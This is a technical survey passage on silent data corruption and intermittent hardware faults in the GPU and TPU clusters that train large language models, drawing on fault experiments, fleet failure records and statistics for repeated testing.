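The harm was clearer in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the 90 runs on faulty nodes, 28 produced models that gave exactly the same answers as those trained on the healthy node. Another 60 produced models that gave some different answers, with accuracy between 3 percentage points lower and 4 points higher. The remaining two models scored zero, which is worse than guessing, so they apparently no longer produced valid answers.

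For comparison, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned on a healthy node with the training questions in a different order. They report that the faults changed no more answers than this reordering did. That is true for most of the tasks, but on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, six faulty nodes changed more answers than the reordering, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6%. However, a single reordering is a weak basis for comparison.

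Both models that scored zero came from Node 6. In one of these runs, the loss spiked near the end, too late for training to recover. Nodes 4 and 7 had similar spikes earlier in the same task and recovered. The other experiments gave no sign that Node 6 was dangerous. Its largest gradient error was 0.4%, and nine nodes had larger ones. Node 11 had the most wrong numbers but never produced a failed model.

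### Training settings that make faults more harmful

In a follow-up experiment, Amazon researchers trained a smaller model on 12 faulty nodes. They varied the learning rate and the weight the optimizer gives to the old average of squared gradients (0.999 in the AdamW formula given earlier).

| Learning rate | Optimizer memory | Worst increase in final loss | Nodes with an increase above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
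| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | One run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% | 6 |

Training is less stable with a high learning rate or a long memory, even on healthy hardware, and faults made the instability worse. The learning rate of 0.005 gave the lowest loss on the healthy node but was among the most dangerous settings for a faulty one.

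With that learning rate, the damage nearly disappeared if the faulty nodes took over from a healthy one after the warm-up, and the worst increase was 0.05%. In the simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, early faults did more harm but also lasted longer. Here the faulty nodes ran for 5,000 steps when they trained from the start and 4,000 when they took over, so duration explains little of the difference. But a healthy start did not always help. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a memory of 0.99, five nodes still ended more than 0.5% worse.

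Whether a fault causes visible errors can depend on the size of the model. One node made no errors with a model of width 1,024 (the number of values that represent each token) but did with a width of 2,048. Another trained the standard model, of width 2,304, without errors but produced NaN values at a width of 6,144. Neither skipping the affected steps nor limiting the size of individual gradients kept that run from failing. A machine that passes a test with a small model may therefore fail on a large one.

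### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on defective GPUs in the clusters where ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains its language models. The team's diagnostic system had found 40 of them, and the team examined 23 in detail. Ten of the 23 had failed stress tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 had caused trouble in actual training runs.

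The hardware faults often looked like software bugs. In one case, a GPU silently corrupted a count of tokens, so the software reserved the wrong amount of memory and crashed later, in code that was correct. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model. Six had loss spikes, at different steps, and the other four ran normally. In such cases, engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug before they suspect the hardware.

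When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. At one per second, 100 million replays would take more than three years, so the lowest rate must come from very short calculations or from an estimate.

Many of the faults were specific to one type of calculation. Four of the 23 GPUs first erred in a plain matrix multiplication, and at least six in operations that contain no matrix multiplication, such as averaging. The researchers tested the first four with different number formats:

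| GPU | Formats with wrong results | Formats with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | float32 | float64, bfloat16, float16, TF32, 8-bit integer |
| 2 | float32, float64, TF32, 8-bit integer | bfloat16, float16 |
| 3 | float64 | float32, bfloat16, float16, TF32, 8-bit integer |
| 4 | float32, float64, TF32, 8-bit integer | bfloat16, float16 |

All four GPUs multiplied matrices correctly in bfloat16, the usual format for training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for more precise formats fail more often because they are larger. This is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it. In further tests, one GPU made errors only when its inputs lay within certain ranges. ECC counts, temperatures and clock speeds did not reveal any of these errors.

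A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter in the first two months of use, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence of ageing rather than manufacturing defects. They also report that error rates usually rose once a GPU had begun to fail, which supports this interpretation. But the dates show only when someone first detected an error, and a manufacturing defect that causes an error only once in millions of calculations could also go unnoticed for a year.

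Standard tests missed most of these GPUs. The vendor's hardware tools detected 30% of them, the common stress test GPU-Burn detected 20%, and a method that searches for sensitive inputs detected 37.5%. Such tests repeat a few calculations on artificial data, so they can easily miss a fault that appears only with a particular operation and particular numbers. Zheng and colleagues report that their own system detected all of them, but this result is largely circular because the list of defective GPUs contains only those the system had already found.

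### Why checksums missed most of the faults

Recomputing everything on a second machine doubles the computation needed for training. Checking a matrix multiplication with a checksum takes much less. Suppose one row of matrix A is (1, 2) and the rows of B are (3, 4) and (5, 6). The corresponding row of the product is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The same sum can be calculated without the product by adding up each row of B to get 7 and 11, then computing 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If the hardware returns 17 instead of 16, the row of the product adds up to 30, which doesn't match the 29 calculated from the rows of B.

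With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on sound hardware. The check that Ma and colleagues used therefore raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where k is the number of products in each sum, u is the relative rounding step of the number format, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest row sums of absolute values. The theory behind this threshold requires k × u to be at most 0.01. For k = 4,096, it is 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16, and in bfloat16 the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes. Ma and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in float32. It raised frequent alarms on Node 14 and few or none on the other 14 faulty nodes.

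They offer several explanations, including that the errors were too small to detect. The threshold is certainly loose. If A and B are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers with a typical size of 1, the entries of the product have a typical size of 64, but the threshold is about 5,700, so a single wrong entry would have to be off by about 90 times its typical size to be detected. Errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, as in at least six of the ByteDance GPUs, or become rarer because the extra checksum work left the accelerators less busy.

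Switching to float32 may also have mattered more than Ma and colleagues suggest. The ByteDance results show that a GPU can fail in one format and work correctly in another, so a machine with a fault in its bfloat16 circuits could pass every check in float32. Node 14 seems to be the opposite case, since it rarely erred in the block-by-block experiment in bfloat16 but often raised alarms in float32.

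Later work has partly solved the threshold problem. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured bfloat16 rounding differences on a fault-free GPU and set a threshold just large enough to avoid nearly all false alarms. In tests with injected faults, the check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits but none in the lowest mantissa bits. *V-ABFT* (2026) adapts the threshold to the variance of the data, but slows the multiplication by about 12%.

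*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance study, provides the best evidence that checksums can catch real faults. GPUs usually add up bfloat16 products in float32 and round the result only at the end. In the clusters studied, only checksums calculated before this rounding located real faults. Of the 18 incidents the team detected, they found six through checksums and related warnings, and the other 12 by comparing calculations that training performs twice anyway. These counts don't compare the methods fairly, because the team applied checksums to only a small sample of calculations to save time.

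### What real machines add to simulations

In a simulation, researchers decide when a fault is active. Tyagi and colleagues made it equally likely at every training step, whereas on real machines the likelihood depended on the load, the size of the model and the input values. Experiments on real hardware also showed that heavy measurement suppresses errors. Ma and colleagues saw this effect, as did Zheng and colleagues, who found that two of their GPUs produced errors less often when closely monitored.

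Real errors also have patterns that a random bit flip doesn't reproduce. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose wrong results recurred at regular intervals across the output matrix, mostly four in a row. They traced these to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose other circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* also found regular patterns in its circuit simulation, which agrees with the field evidence. On another GPU, the correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, and the wrong ones were close to zero, large with the opposite sign, or infinite.

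On Node 11, 2.9% of the numbers were wrong, so each accelerator passed on about half a million wrong values per attention block. That is more than the 100,000 that Xia and colleagues corrupted in their harsher simulations, yet the node's loss curve looked normal. This fits the finding by Altenbernd and colleagues that the forward pass tolerates many errors, though most of Node 11's errors may have been small. Ma and colleagues also judged the loss from plotted curves, which would hide the differences of a few thousandths that could be measured in the simulations.

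Using machines with real faults made the experiments more realistic, but the researchers couldn't choose where a fault struck or turn it off. Ma and colleagues also couldn't physically inspect the hardware for the defect. They trained each model entirely on one faulty node. In a large cluster, averaging with healthy machines would dilute most of the faulty node's errors, but the run would last far longer than 2,500 steps.

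### Only machines that a test had caught

Researchers can study a faulty machine only after someone discovers the fault. The 15 faulty nodes had failed the provider's tests, and more than half of the 23 ByteDance GPUs had disrupted a training run. A machine that passes every test and causes no noticeable disruption would not be among the faulty machines in either study. It might instead be used as a healthy machine for comparison, although the 15 healthy nodes agreed perfectly, which makes this unlikely for any fault that often causes errors.

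Many faults may go unnoticed. Lei and colleagues checked calculations continuously during training, and only three of their 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Engineers who investigated only visible failures would have missed the other 15.

The most obvious faults are also missing, because manufacturers and data centres remove those machines before anyone uses them. This screening affects measured detection rates. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines, while earlier ByteDance work had reported a rate of about 70%. They attribute the gap mainly to earlier screening, and both figures could be right. If a test catches 70 of 100 defective GPUs before deployment, the remaining 30 are those it is bad at catching, and repeating it might find only seven or eight of them.

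The machines in these studies therefore had faults subtle enough to pass the early tests but frequent or disruptive enough to be found later. Their error rates are probably higher than those of the faulty machines still in service, so applying them to a whole fleet would exaggerate the harm per machine. Counting only the known machines would underestimate how many are faulty. The undiscovered ones may also be harmful, since Node 6 ruined two models with errors in a few numbers per billion.

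## Failure records from large computing fleets

To find out how common defective machines are, a company has to test its whole fleet, including the machines that seem to work. The first companies to publish such results tested ordinary processors (CPUs), not AI accelerators.

### Surveys of processors

| Company and year | Faulty parts found | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | A few processor cores | Every several thousand machines |
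| Facebook (now Meta), 2021 | Hundreds of processors | Hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Alibaba, 2023 | 3.6 processors | Every 10,000 processors (over a million tested in 32 months) |

The companies use different denominators, but their rates per machine are similar. Alibaba's figure would be about seven per 10,000 machines if each had two processors, as many servers do, and Facebook's is roughly one per thousand. Google's is near one bad core per thousand machines, or one core in 50,000 if each machine has 50 cores.

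These surveys are dated because they cover CPUs made before today's accelerators. In the 2025 comparison mentioned earlier, Meta reported SDC in about one device per thousand and bit flips from particles in about one per million. Meta gave neither a time period nor the number of devices tested, so the thousandfold gap is only a rough indication that defects now matter more than particle strikes.

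The share of defective devices found also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Meta's Fleetscanner tests each machine every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Its Ripple tool runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in program crashes instead of running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%. If this means it finds 41% more defective devices, a survey that used only tests and found one defective device per thousand would have missed at least another 0.4 per thousand.

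### The source of the 40% figure

Surveys of defective processors don't show how many faults are intermittent and how many are transient. Papers often use a figure of 40% for the intermittent share. Rashid and colleagues, for example, write in the abstract of their simulation study that intermittent errors cause 40% of processor failures in real-world machines. Their source, *Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan, 2011), reports a narrower measurement.

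Nightingale and colleagues analysed reports from about 950,000 Windows PCs over eight months of 2008. They counted a processor failure when the processor or its supporting chips detected an internal fault, such as a parity error in a cache, and Windows crashed. Of the PCs that crashed this way, 30% did so more than once.

A marginal PC may crash only once, and a sound one twice by coincidence, so the researchers corrected for this with two equations:

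PCs with one crash = (1 − θ) × T + φ × I

PCs with several crashes = θ × T + (1 − φ) × I

T and I are the unknown numbers of PCs with transient and intermittent faults. θ is the chance that a transient fault looks recurrent, and φ is the chance that an intermittent one looks like a one-off. Few PCs crashed at all, so θ is tiny. The published results then imply that φ is about 0.23, because 30% = (1 − 0.23) × 39%. This means the researchers estimated that nearly a quarter of the PCs with intermittent faults had crashed only once, which raised the intermittent share from 30% to 39%. For memory crashes the estimate was 19%.

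The 39% is a share of PCs, not of crashes. PCs with intermittent faults crash repeatedly, so their share of crashes is larger. After a first crash, the chance of a second was 1 in 3.3, and after a second, the chance of a third was 1 in 1.8. If the chance of each further crash stayed at 1 in 1.8, 100 PCs with at least one crash would have about 168 crashes in total. The 61 PCs with transient faults would crash once each, and the other 107 crashes, or 64%, would come from intermittent faults.

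The study also missed several kinds of fault. A PC with a permanent fault that stops it from restarting can't send a report. A fault that recurs once a year would probably have counted as transient, because only 124,591 of the PCs accumulated at least 30 days of running time. Most importantly for neural networks, the hardware had detected every processor failure in the study, so the 39% doesn't measure how much silent corruption is intermittent. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge some of this later in their paper, noting that the study covers only "a small class of processor errors".

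The evidence that failures recur is more useful than the 39% figure. Among PCs with at least five days of running time, 1 in 330 had a processor crash. After a first crash, the chance of a second was 1 in 3.3, a hundred times higher. Across the PCs studied, the mean time to failure was 6.56 years of running time before a first crash and 13.5 days after it. The first crash may have damaged the PC, but the same pattern would appear if a few PCs were already faulty and had most of the first crashes.

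Memory crashes point to lasting defects too. Of the PCs with repeated single-bit memory failures, 79% had at least two failures in which the same bit flipped at the same address, a repeat that particle strikes would almost never cause.

### Silent corruption in training runs

The best-known record from neural network training is Meta's for Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on reliable data storage. Tyagi and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of the interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption (SDC).

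Six interruptions give only an imprecise estimate of the rate. If such interruptions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 2.2 to 13.1. If the true average were 2.2, there would be six or more interruptions only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 13.1, six or fewer would be equally rare.

| | Low | Observed | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC interruptions in 54 days | 2.2 | 6 | 13.1 |
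| One every | 25 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Rate per GPU (FIT) | 100 | 280 | 620 |

Google's figure for the first Gemini model, one SDC event every week or two, lies within this range. But the figure was an expected frequency rather than a count, and Google didn't publish how many chips the run used, so the rate per chip is unknown. Later papers describe the figure less accurately. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* presents it as a reported frequency, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* lists it under a heading about Meta without naming Google.

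A range of 2 to 13 may still be too narrow, because SDC interruptions are probably not independent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions of a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems (NaN values or silent corruption that showed up when engineers evaluated the model) caused 37 of them, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers.

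For a count of 37 independent events, the 95% interval would be 26 to 51. For seven bad servers it is about 3 to 14, much wider in relative terms. The second range is the better guide to what might happen in another cluster of this size, because the number of events depends mainly on how many bad servers the cluster happens to contain. If two or three servers caused the six interruptions of Llama 3, the uncertainty there is also larger than it would be for six independent events.

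Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Since GPUs run threads in groups of 32, a whole group may have malfunctioned at once, though Salpekar and colleagues don't suggest this explanation.

Similar clustering appeared in a much older record of data corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* describes a 2007 test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, that wrote about 97 petabytes of data across 3,000 computers over six months. The test found 500 errors on 100 of the computers. If the errors had been spread randomly, they would have affected about 460 computers.

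### Devices, events, interruptions and steps

If one marginal GPU in a cluster miscalculates in one of every hundred training steps, and each step takes ten seconds, it corrupts about 86 steps a day and possibly millions of numbers. The GPU would appear once in a survey of defective devices. In a record of interruptions, it would appear once if engineers found it after the first restart, five times if they restarted the job five times before finding it, and not at all if the loss looked normal. For Gemini 2.5, Google instead published the share of training steps that its software repeated because of suspected corruption.

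Converting one of these counts into another requires knowing how often each defective device makes an error and how likely someone is to notice, and fleet records contain neither number. At one defective device per thousand, Llama 3's cluster should have had about 16 defective GPUs, but that estimate can't be checked against the six interruptions. Six GPUs may have caused one interruption each while ten more went unnoticed. Or tests may have removed nearly all the defective GPUs before the run, and a single remaining one may have caused all six interruptions.

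The failure rate depends on whether "device" means a server or a GPU. In the later Meta job, seven of the roughly 4,000 servers were bad, or 1.7 per thousand, which is somewhat more than the one per thousand that Meta gives for devices. If each of the seven contained one bad GPU, only about 0.2 GPUs per thousand were bad.

Fleet records and beam experiments count different events, so their rates are not directly comparable. The proton test of Google's TPU described earlier counted every wrong result and suggested that particles at sea level cause silent errors at a rate of about 100 FIT per chip. The 280 FIT for Llama 3 includes only problems serious enough to stop the training. At 100 FIT, particles would have caused about two silent errors in the 54 days, probably without serious effect on the network. If H100s are about as sensitive as the TPU, most of the six interruptions therefore came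 from defective hardware.

### GPU errors on the Delta system

A much more detailed public record comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed the error messages that Nvidia's driver wrote to Delta's system logs. They counted identical messages from the same GPU as one error if the messages came within five seconds of each other.

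An earlier version of the study by Cui and colleagues covered 848 GPUs of two types, the A40 and the A100, over 855 days. It recorded 63,253 errors, about 61% of which were memory errors that the GPU had failed to confine to the affected program. One GPU produced 99% of these memory errors, or about three-fifths of all the errors recorded.

Counting that GPU's errors could reverse one of the study's main conclusions. The earlier version reports that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, with one error per 26,093 node-hours compared with one per 800. This excludes unconfined memory errors because so few GPUs produced them. If they are included, memory has an error every 108 node-hours and is seven times less reliable than the other hardware. Excluding them makes sense for a typical GPU, but an operator who has such a GPU in the cluster can't ignore them.

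The later version compares 448 A100s with 608 of the newer H100s. Calculated from its counts and GPU-hours, the rates were:

| Errors per million GPU-hours | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit, which translates addresses | 920 | 820 |
| NVLink, the connection between GPUs | 200 | 0 |
| Memory errors that ECC could not correct | 3.5 | 11 |
| GPU no longer reachable | 1 | 0 |

Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 as on the A100, but each H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory, 2.4 times as much as an A100. Per gigabyte, the rate was only a third higher, and with 34 errors on one type and 24 on the other, chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the H100's larger memory.

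The H100s had no NVLink errors, whereas they would have had about 430 at the A100's rate. The newer GPU therefore had more reliable connections, though it was worse in another respect. However, the H100 data cover only 146 days, and these GPUs were used somewhat less than the A100s.

Not all of these errors come from faulty hardware. A program that tries to read an invalid address also causes an error in the memory management unit, so ordinary programming mistakes may account for much of the largest category. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 uncorrectable memory errors were repeated single-bit errors at the same location, which suggests a weak memory cell rather than particle strikes. On the H100s, 17 of the 24 were double-bit errors. The rates exclude silent corruption because the logs contain only errors that the hardware reported.

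### Interruptions in larger clusters

If larger clusters fail more often only because they have more devices, the interruption rate per device should stay the same as clusters grow. The next table gives this rate per 8,000 GPUs, or 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each.

| | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
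| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Estimate by Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6.4 |
| Projection cited in *Unix Tools* | 131,072 | 14 minutes | 6.3 |

The later job used twice as many GPUs as the Llama 3 job, but the time between interruptions fell by only about a sixth because the interruption rate per GPU fell by 40%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to fixing specific problems and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. Faulty GPU computation used to be the most common cause of interruptions and is now fourth, behind GPU memory, devices on the PCIe bus (which connects components inside a server) and communication timeouts.

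The last two rows are probably projections from an older failure rate, rather than evidence that the rate per GPU nearly triples in very large clusters. Both imply almost the same rate per GPU, which is well within the range of 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days that Meta recorded on its research clusters in earlier years. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so a higher failure rate at that scale remains possible.

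They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time training if it failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to recover. At the failure rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs, however, the cluster would fail every 50 minutes and spend 80% of its time training.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later model family, describes hardware interruptions several times an hour. Google trained the models on multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs but doesn't give the number of groups. Assuming three interruptions an hour, the rate per chip would be more than eight times that of Llama 3 if there were two groups, and equal to it if there were 17. The larger number of chips could therefore fully explain the more frequent interruptions, but the report doesn't give enough information to confirm this.

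It does show that frequent interruptions need not waste much time. When part of the system failed, the rest continued at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delayed the run by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. With three interruptions an hour, ten-minute delays would have wasted half the run.

Engineers sometimes exaggerate the effect of fleet size on failures. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, an Nvidia conference talk, Hoffman and Smith (2026) call a failure rate of 0.01% "a daily guarantee" above 10,000 GPUs. If the rate is per GPU per day, 10,000 GPUs have one failure a day on average, but 37% of days have none.

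### Faster, smaller and more complex chips

The effect of thinner electrical margins is clearest in the old PC data. Nightingale and colleagues compared PCs running at or near their rated speed with PCs whose owners or sellers had raised the clock speed by more than 5%:

| Chance of a processor crash in eight months | Not overclocked | Overclocked |
|---|---|---|
| Processor maker A | 1 in 400 | 1 in 21 |
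| Processor maker B | 1 in 390 | 1 in 86 |

Overclocking does not make a chip more complex, yet crashes were 19 times as common on overclocked chips from one maker and 4.5 times as common on those from the other. Owners who overclock may also buy different PCs or use them more heavily, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

PCs running slightly below their rated speed did better than those at that speed, with a 1 in 460 chance of a processor crash compared with 1 in 330. (Nightingale and colleagues write that slower PCs were 39% to 80% less likely to crash, depending on the type of failure. Their figures actually show that PCs at the rated speed were 39% to 80% *more* likely to crash, which makes the slower ones 28% to 44% less likely.)

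After excluding overclocked PCs, Nightingale and colleagues found no sign that faster processors crashed more often per clock cycle. Constantinescu, however, concluded from errors on 193 servers that higher speeds and densities raise the risk of intermittent faults. The PC data don't refute that conclusion, because the two studies examined different machines and failures, but a fast chip with an adequate margin can still be reliable.

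*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* repeats a much more dramatic claim, that soft errors rose from one a year in chips made with 65-nanometre technology to one every 1.5 hours at 16 nanometres. That would be a nearly 6,000-fold increase, but the paper doesn't give the number of chips or the amount of memory for either figure, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from smaller transistors rather than larger systems.

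### Spare GPUs in Prometheus

Meta's newest large cluster, Prometheus in Ohio, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the number of devices. Meta describes the cluster in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Its racks join 72 GPUs through NVLink, whereas earlier H100 servers joined eight. The news site ServerNews gives Meta's figures in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), an article on the cluster's idle GPUs.

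Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, which Meta cut to about 11 within a year. That is still nearly five times the rate of 2.3 in the 32,000-GPU job. Because both rates are per 8,000 GPUs, Prometheus's larger GPU count can't directly explain the difference. Its more complex racks and the newness of its hardware probably do. Meta may also define an interruption differently here. ServerNews describes it as almost any problem that sends a job back to its last saved copy, whether or not a GPU has failed.

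The NVLink connections in Meta's Prometheus cluster, which has more than 600,000 of them, were one of the hardest problems. Even a slight loss of signal quality could give a link an intermittent fault, making it drop out and recover repeatedly. Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests racks to find unreliable ones before use.

The racks presumably did not become simpler during that year, so most of the early interruptions must have come from problems that engineers could fix or work around. Meta aims for two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, a slightly lower rate than in the 32,000-GPU job. If it succeeds, many of the extra interruptions caused by the racks' complexity will have been temporary.

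Meta uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack at any time and keeps the other eight as spares. Before this arrangement, one failed GPU could stop training across the whole rack. Now a spare takes over, so the job recovers faster, although failures still interrupt it just as often. This leaves 11% of the GPUs idle, which would be about 111,000 GPUs if Meta reaches its planned total of about a million.

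Eight spares seem like a lot if GPUs fail independently. If 1% of GPUs were unavailable at random, about half of the racks would lack at least one GPU, but only about one rack in 21 million would lack more than eight. Meta may have chosen eight for other reasons. The GPUs in these racks sit four to a tray, so one faulty tray can disable four at once, and 64 is a convenient number for dividing up calculations.

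### Faults missing from the records

Fleet records leave out faults that nobody noticed, and it is hard to estimate how many there were. At ByteDance, continuous checks found 18 incidents, only three of which caused a visible failure. If the same ratio applied to Llama 3, its six SDC interruptions would correspond to about 36 incidents. But Meta may have noticed a different share of its incidents, and ByteDance's checks must have missed some.

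A company with two detection methods could estimate the number of missed devices from their overlap, as biologists do when they catch, mark and recapture animals. If one method finds 60 defective devices, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

although the company has found only 80. This assumes that the methods miss devices independently. In practice, faults that appear only under rare conditions will tend to escape both, so the true total would be higher. Meta has three methods but hasn't published how much their results overlap.

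Records also contain misattributed faults. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of their interruptions to hardware, but the categories that name a piece of hardware, together with silent corruption and numerical problems, add up to only 65%. The rest must include some of the communication timeouts, unexplained reboots, crashes of the operating system's core and maintenance stops. They write that the operating system problems may have come from hardware or software. Software faults can also be counted as hardware failures. Many of the disk failures in their hardware count came from a bug in the disks' firmware, which is their built-in software.

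*Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a hardware fault that looked like a software problem. Six days into a firmware update, so many machines in one zone restarted uncleanly that an automated check stopped the update. Engineers first blamed the new firmware, but the machines had already been stuck for hours because of a known hardware problem, which the restart exposed. The engineers changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, and the update went ahead.

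Salpekar and colleagues tested their own tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in dozens of training jobs. The tool identified the server responsible in 97.8% of cases. But all of these failures made the jobs hang, and a server that returns wrong numbers on time doesn't leave that evidence.

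## Repeating a computation to identify the kind of fault

A single error in a log could come from either a transient or an intermittent fault, and repeating the calculation on the same machine can help distinguish them. The repeat should give the right answer if the fault was transient and produce an error again if it is permanent. If the fault is intermittent, either can happen, depending on whether the condition that activates the fault still holds.

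The repeated computation has to start from a fresh copy of the data, because a flipped bit in a stored weight would otherwise give the same wrong answer and make a working chip look faulty.

### How many repeats are enough

Suppose that a fault shows in a fraction a of all tests. A single test misses it with probability 1 − a. If k tests are independent, the probabilities multiply:

chance that all k tests miss the fault = (1 − a)^k

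For a = 1%, this is 0.99^100, or 37%, after 100 tests and 5% after 300.

| Share of tests in which the fault shows | Missed after 100 tests | Missed after 300 tests | Tests needed to cut the chance of a miss to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically never | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.9997% | 300 million |

For rare faults, the number in the last column is about 3 ÷ a. The bottom row is realistic, because some of the defective ByteDance GPUs described earlier produced errors that rarely. Zheng and colleagues estimate how much computation it takes to find a defective GPU by repeating training. If the fault visibly changes the loss in 1% of runs, the search takes about 2.9% of the computation needed to train the whole model. If it does so in 0.01% of runs, the search takes 2.9 times as much computation as the training.

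A few clean repeats can easily mislead. In the ByteDance case described earlier, six of ten identical runs had loss spikes, but the third and fourth were both clean. If each run has a 60% chance of spiking, two consecutive runs will both be clean 16% of the time, and engineers who stopped after the fourth run might have attributed the first spikes to chance. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If the true rate is 2%, another 50 runs would all be clean 36% of the time.

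### Tests under the wrong conditions

The formula overestimates the chance of finding the fault if the test doesn't recreate the heat, load and data of the original job, because a then has a different value in the test. The circuit with three triggers in the earlier example had one error in 6,000 operations under heavy load and one in 8 million under light load. A test of 18,000 operations would find this fault 95% of the time under heavy load, but only 0.2% of the time under light load.

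Using an average value of *a* also makes the result look too good. Suppose that half of all faulty chips show their fault in 1.99% of tests and the other half in 0.01%. The average is 1%, which implies that 300 tests would miss 5% of the chips. They would actually miss 49%, because they would miss nearly all of the second group.

Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. The GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but a month later the corruption returned and the tool reported the same fault. An operator who had relied on the offline tests would have kept a defective GPU.

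*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU fault that depended on the type of data and didn't recur reliably. Engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines responsible.

### Sorting faults during a chip test

A test built into the chip can repeat a failed step at once, before the temperature and voltage have changed much. *Adaptive Bayesian Diagnosis of Intermittent Faults* (Rodríguez Gómez, Cook and colleagues, 2014) divides such a test into sessions of 32 input patterns. The test hardware compresses the chip's responses in each session into a short signature. If the signature is wrong, the hardware repeats the session once.

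| Signature in the second run | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Correct | Transient or intermittent fault |
| Wrong in the same way | Permanent or intermittent fault |
| Wrong in a different way | Intermittent fault, or a second transient one |

An intermittent fault is possible in every row, so one repeat can't identify it. The method also counts the failed sessions. If transient faults affect one pattern in 100,000, the probability that a session fails is 1 − 0.99999^32, or 0.03%. More than ten failures in one test would be practically impossible without a lasting weakness. In the remaining cases, the method calculates how likely the observed signatures would be with an intermittent fault at each suspect location and with transient faults alone.

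Rodríguez Gómez and colleagues simulated 10,209 intermittent faults in ten industrial circuits. Of these, 1,343 never showed during the test. The method correctly flagged 97.8% of the others as intermittent or permanent, slightly less than the "more than 98%" in the paper's abstract. For 84% of the faults that showed, at least one session failed in the same way twice, as it would with a permanent fault. In 188 cases, only one session failed and its repeat was clean, and the method wrongly labelled these faults transient.

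The method also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the circuits that had only transient faults as having lasting ones. This was mostly because it deliberately assumes a lasting fault whenever both runs of a session go wrong in different ways. More repeats would reduce these false alarms. The simulated transient faults were much more frequent than particle strikes would be.

### Returned chips with no fault found

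Engineers who examine a chip returned by a customer can't repeat the test under the original conditions. More than half of returned chips can show no fault on inspection, according to a 2005 paper cited by Kochte, Dalirsani and colleagues (2015) in *Intermittent and Transient Fault Diagnosis on Sparse Code Signatures*. In the car industry, workshops usually replace a suspect control unit for safety even if it passes their tests.

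Some of the returned chips may have had a transient fault and could go back into service. Others may have an intermittent fault that appears only under the vibration or heat of a moving car. The inspection result is the same for both, so it doesn't show that half of the returned chips are sound.

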